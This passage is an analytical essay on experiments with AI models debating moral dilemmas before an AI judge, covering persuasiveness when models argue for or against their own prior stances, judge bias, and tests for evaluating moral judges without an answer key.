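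The researchers first measured the debaters' prior stances. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its stance. The models then answered reworded versions. If any of the four was inconsistent, the researchers dropped the question, which left 145 questions. This may have removed many of the hardest dilemmas, since a model with no settled stance is more likely to change its answer.

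Each model then debated each of the others on every question, with three turns a side. The debates came in two formats:

- In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's argument until the round was over. Both models defended both sides, and the judge read the arguments in both orders.
- In sequential debates, the second speaker could read and answer what the first had just said.

A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged all the debates. The debaters sometimes received a description of a judge with a strong personality, but the actual judge had instructions to be objective.

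The researchers gave each model two chess-style ratings for persuasiveness, one for debates in which it defended its prior stance and one for debates in which it argued against that stance. All four models were more persuasive when defending their prior stance. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models.

Another AI model, GPT-5-chat, then compared pairs of arguments without knowing the models' prior stances. Each pair came from the same model on the same question, with one argument for its prior stance and one against it. GPT-5-chat more often rated the argument against the prior stance higher for relevance, clarity and use of evidence. So the models won more often with the arguments that GPT-5-chat tended to rate lower. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments,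 as it can in people, but they doubt that findings about human liars apply straightforwardly to AI systems.

The judge's own opinions could explain both results. In simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model was defending it. One of the questions is whether a court judge should accept a bribe. Presumably all four debaters and the AI judge think not. A model that defends refusing the bribe is then arguing for its prior stance, and it will usually win even against an ingenious case for bribery, whether or not sincerity helps it. Researchers could separate the effect of the judge's opinions from any effect of sincerity by looking only at questions on which the debaters' prior stances differ.

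A debater is sincere when it argues for the answer it would otherwise give. For a realist, moral truth does not depend on what the debater argues or would answer, so even if sincerity does make models more persuasive, the sincere side can be wrong. Suppose the sincere side wins 70% of debates between models that share their moral opinions. If those opinions are right on 80% of questions, the correct side wins 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If they are right on only 30%, the correct side wins 42% of the time. The researchers think their finding supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It does so only if "lying" means arguing against one's own opinion, whether or not that opinion is true.

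They also say they couldn't measure the judge's accuracy. We can set limits on it if we assume that each question has one correct answer. A judge that chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average was right 84.5% of the time if its usual answers were all correct, and 15.5% of the time if they were all wrong. The experiment is compatible with any accuracy from 15.5% to 84.5%.

### Tests that need no moral answer key

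Researchers can find some faults in a moral judge without knowing the moral answers. Each test in the table can reveal a fault, but a judge with mistaken moral views could still pass it.

| Test | Sign of a fault | A mistaken judge who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the speaking order | The other side wins | One who always sides with neighbours |
| Reword the case without changing it | The verdict changes | One who applies a false principle consistently |
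| Use different judges | They disagree | Any of a group who learned the same error |
| Point out a bias that the judge disowns | The bias continues | One with a bias that nobody recognises as one |
| Ask about uncontroversial cases | The judge gets them wrong | One who is wrong only about disputed cases |

**Speaking order.** Speaking first may help in some debates and hurt in others. In the moral debates, the AI judge favoured the second speaker. In the detective debates, people favoured the first speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed within each of their four stories, so the stories may explain part of this difference. Developers can check for bias in either direction by running each debate in both orders and treating the verdict as unreliable if it changes.

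**Wording.** In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, at least one of the four models failed this test on 155 of the 300 questions. The test is harder to design for ethics than for facts, because the experimenter has to decide whether two descriptions are of the same case. Alice might replace "your neighbour" with "someone who lives ten yards away" and say that nothing important has changed. Bob would object that she had left out the relationship his whole argument depends on, so an experimenter who accepted her wording would be taking her side.

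**Agreement between judges.** Agreement is stronger evidence if the judges decide separately. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* reports that language models discussing everyday dilemmas often reached consensus because some stuck to their first answer and others gave way. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern on factual questions. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one only 17.7%. Separate judges can also share errors, as Kohli's nine models did. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three language models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three repeated 82 of 83 confident mistakes by one judging system.

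**Admitted biases.** These tests come closest to measuring moral improvement, because the judge accepts the standard. If judges agree that an applicant's name shouldn't affect a hiring decision, researchers can see whether debate reduces its effect. Repeating the résumé study this way has a weakness, Irving and Askell note, because the employers in the original didn't know they were part of an experiment. Judges who do know may take more care than usual to avoid bias. A larger limitation is that someone has to recognise the bias first. Bob doesn't think favouring neighbours is a bias, so a judge who agrees with him would see nothing to correct.

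**Uncontroversial cases.** One of the dilemmas asks whether a personal trainer should claim more qualifications than they have. We would rightly distrust a judge who said yes. But an answer key made of uncontroversial cases contains whatever mistakes nearly everyone makes. A key written by someone who shared John Locke's views might have included the claim that governments needn't tolerate atheists, and a judge with a perfect score would have been wrong about that.

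Irving and Askell also consider choosing judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, experts or people who have more time to think. They would like to find a method that works without a source of truth, but they point out that researchers need such a source to check whether the method works. Researchers could test a method on factual questions and then use it in ethics, but they would again be assuming that skill at judging transfers.

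These tests are still worth running, because a judge who changes sides with the speaking order or is easily swayed by irrelevant details is a poor source of evidence on any theory of ethics. Passing would give us some reason to trust a judge if people with mistaken moral principles were more likely to fail, for example because their principles led them into contradictions. But a judge who counts a neighbour's pain twice as much as a stranger's needn't contradict themselves. They could give the same verdict in either speaking order and under every fair rewording, ignore the neighbour's race and religion, and condemn cruelty as firmly as anyone. A judge who counts everyone's pain equally could do all of this too, and the two would still disagree about how much a stranger's pain matters.
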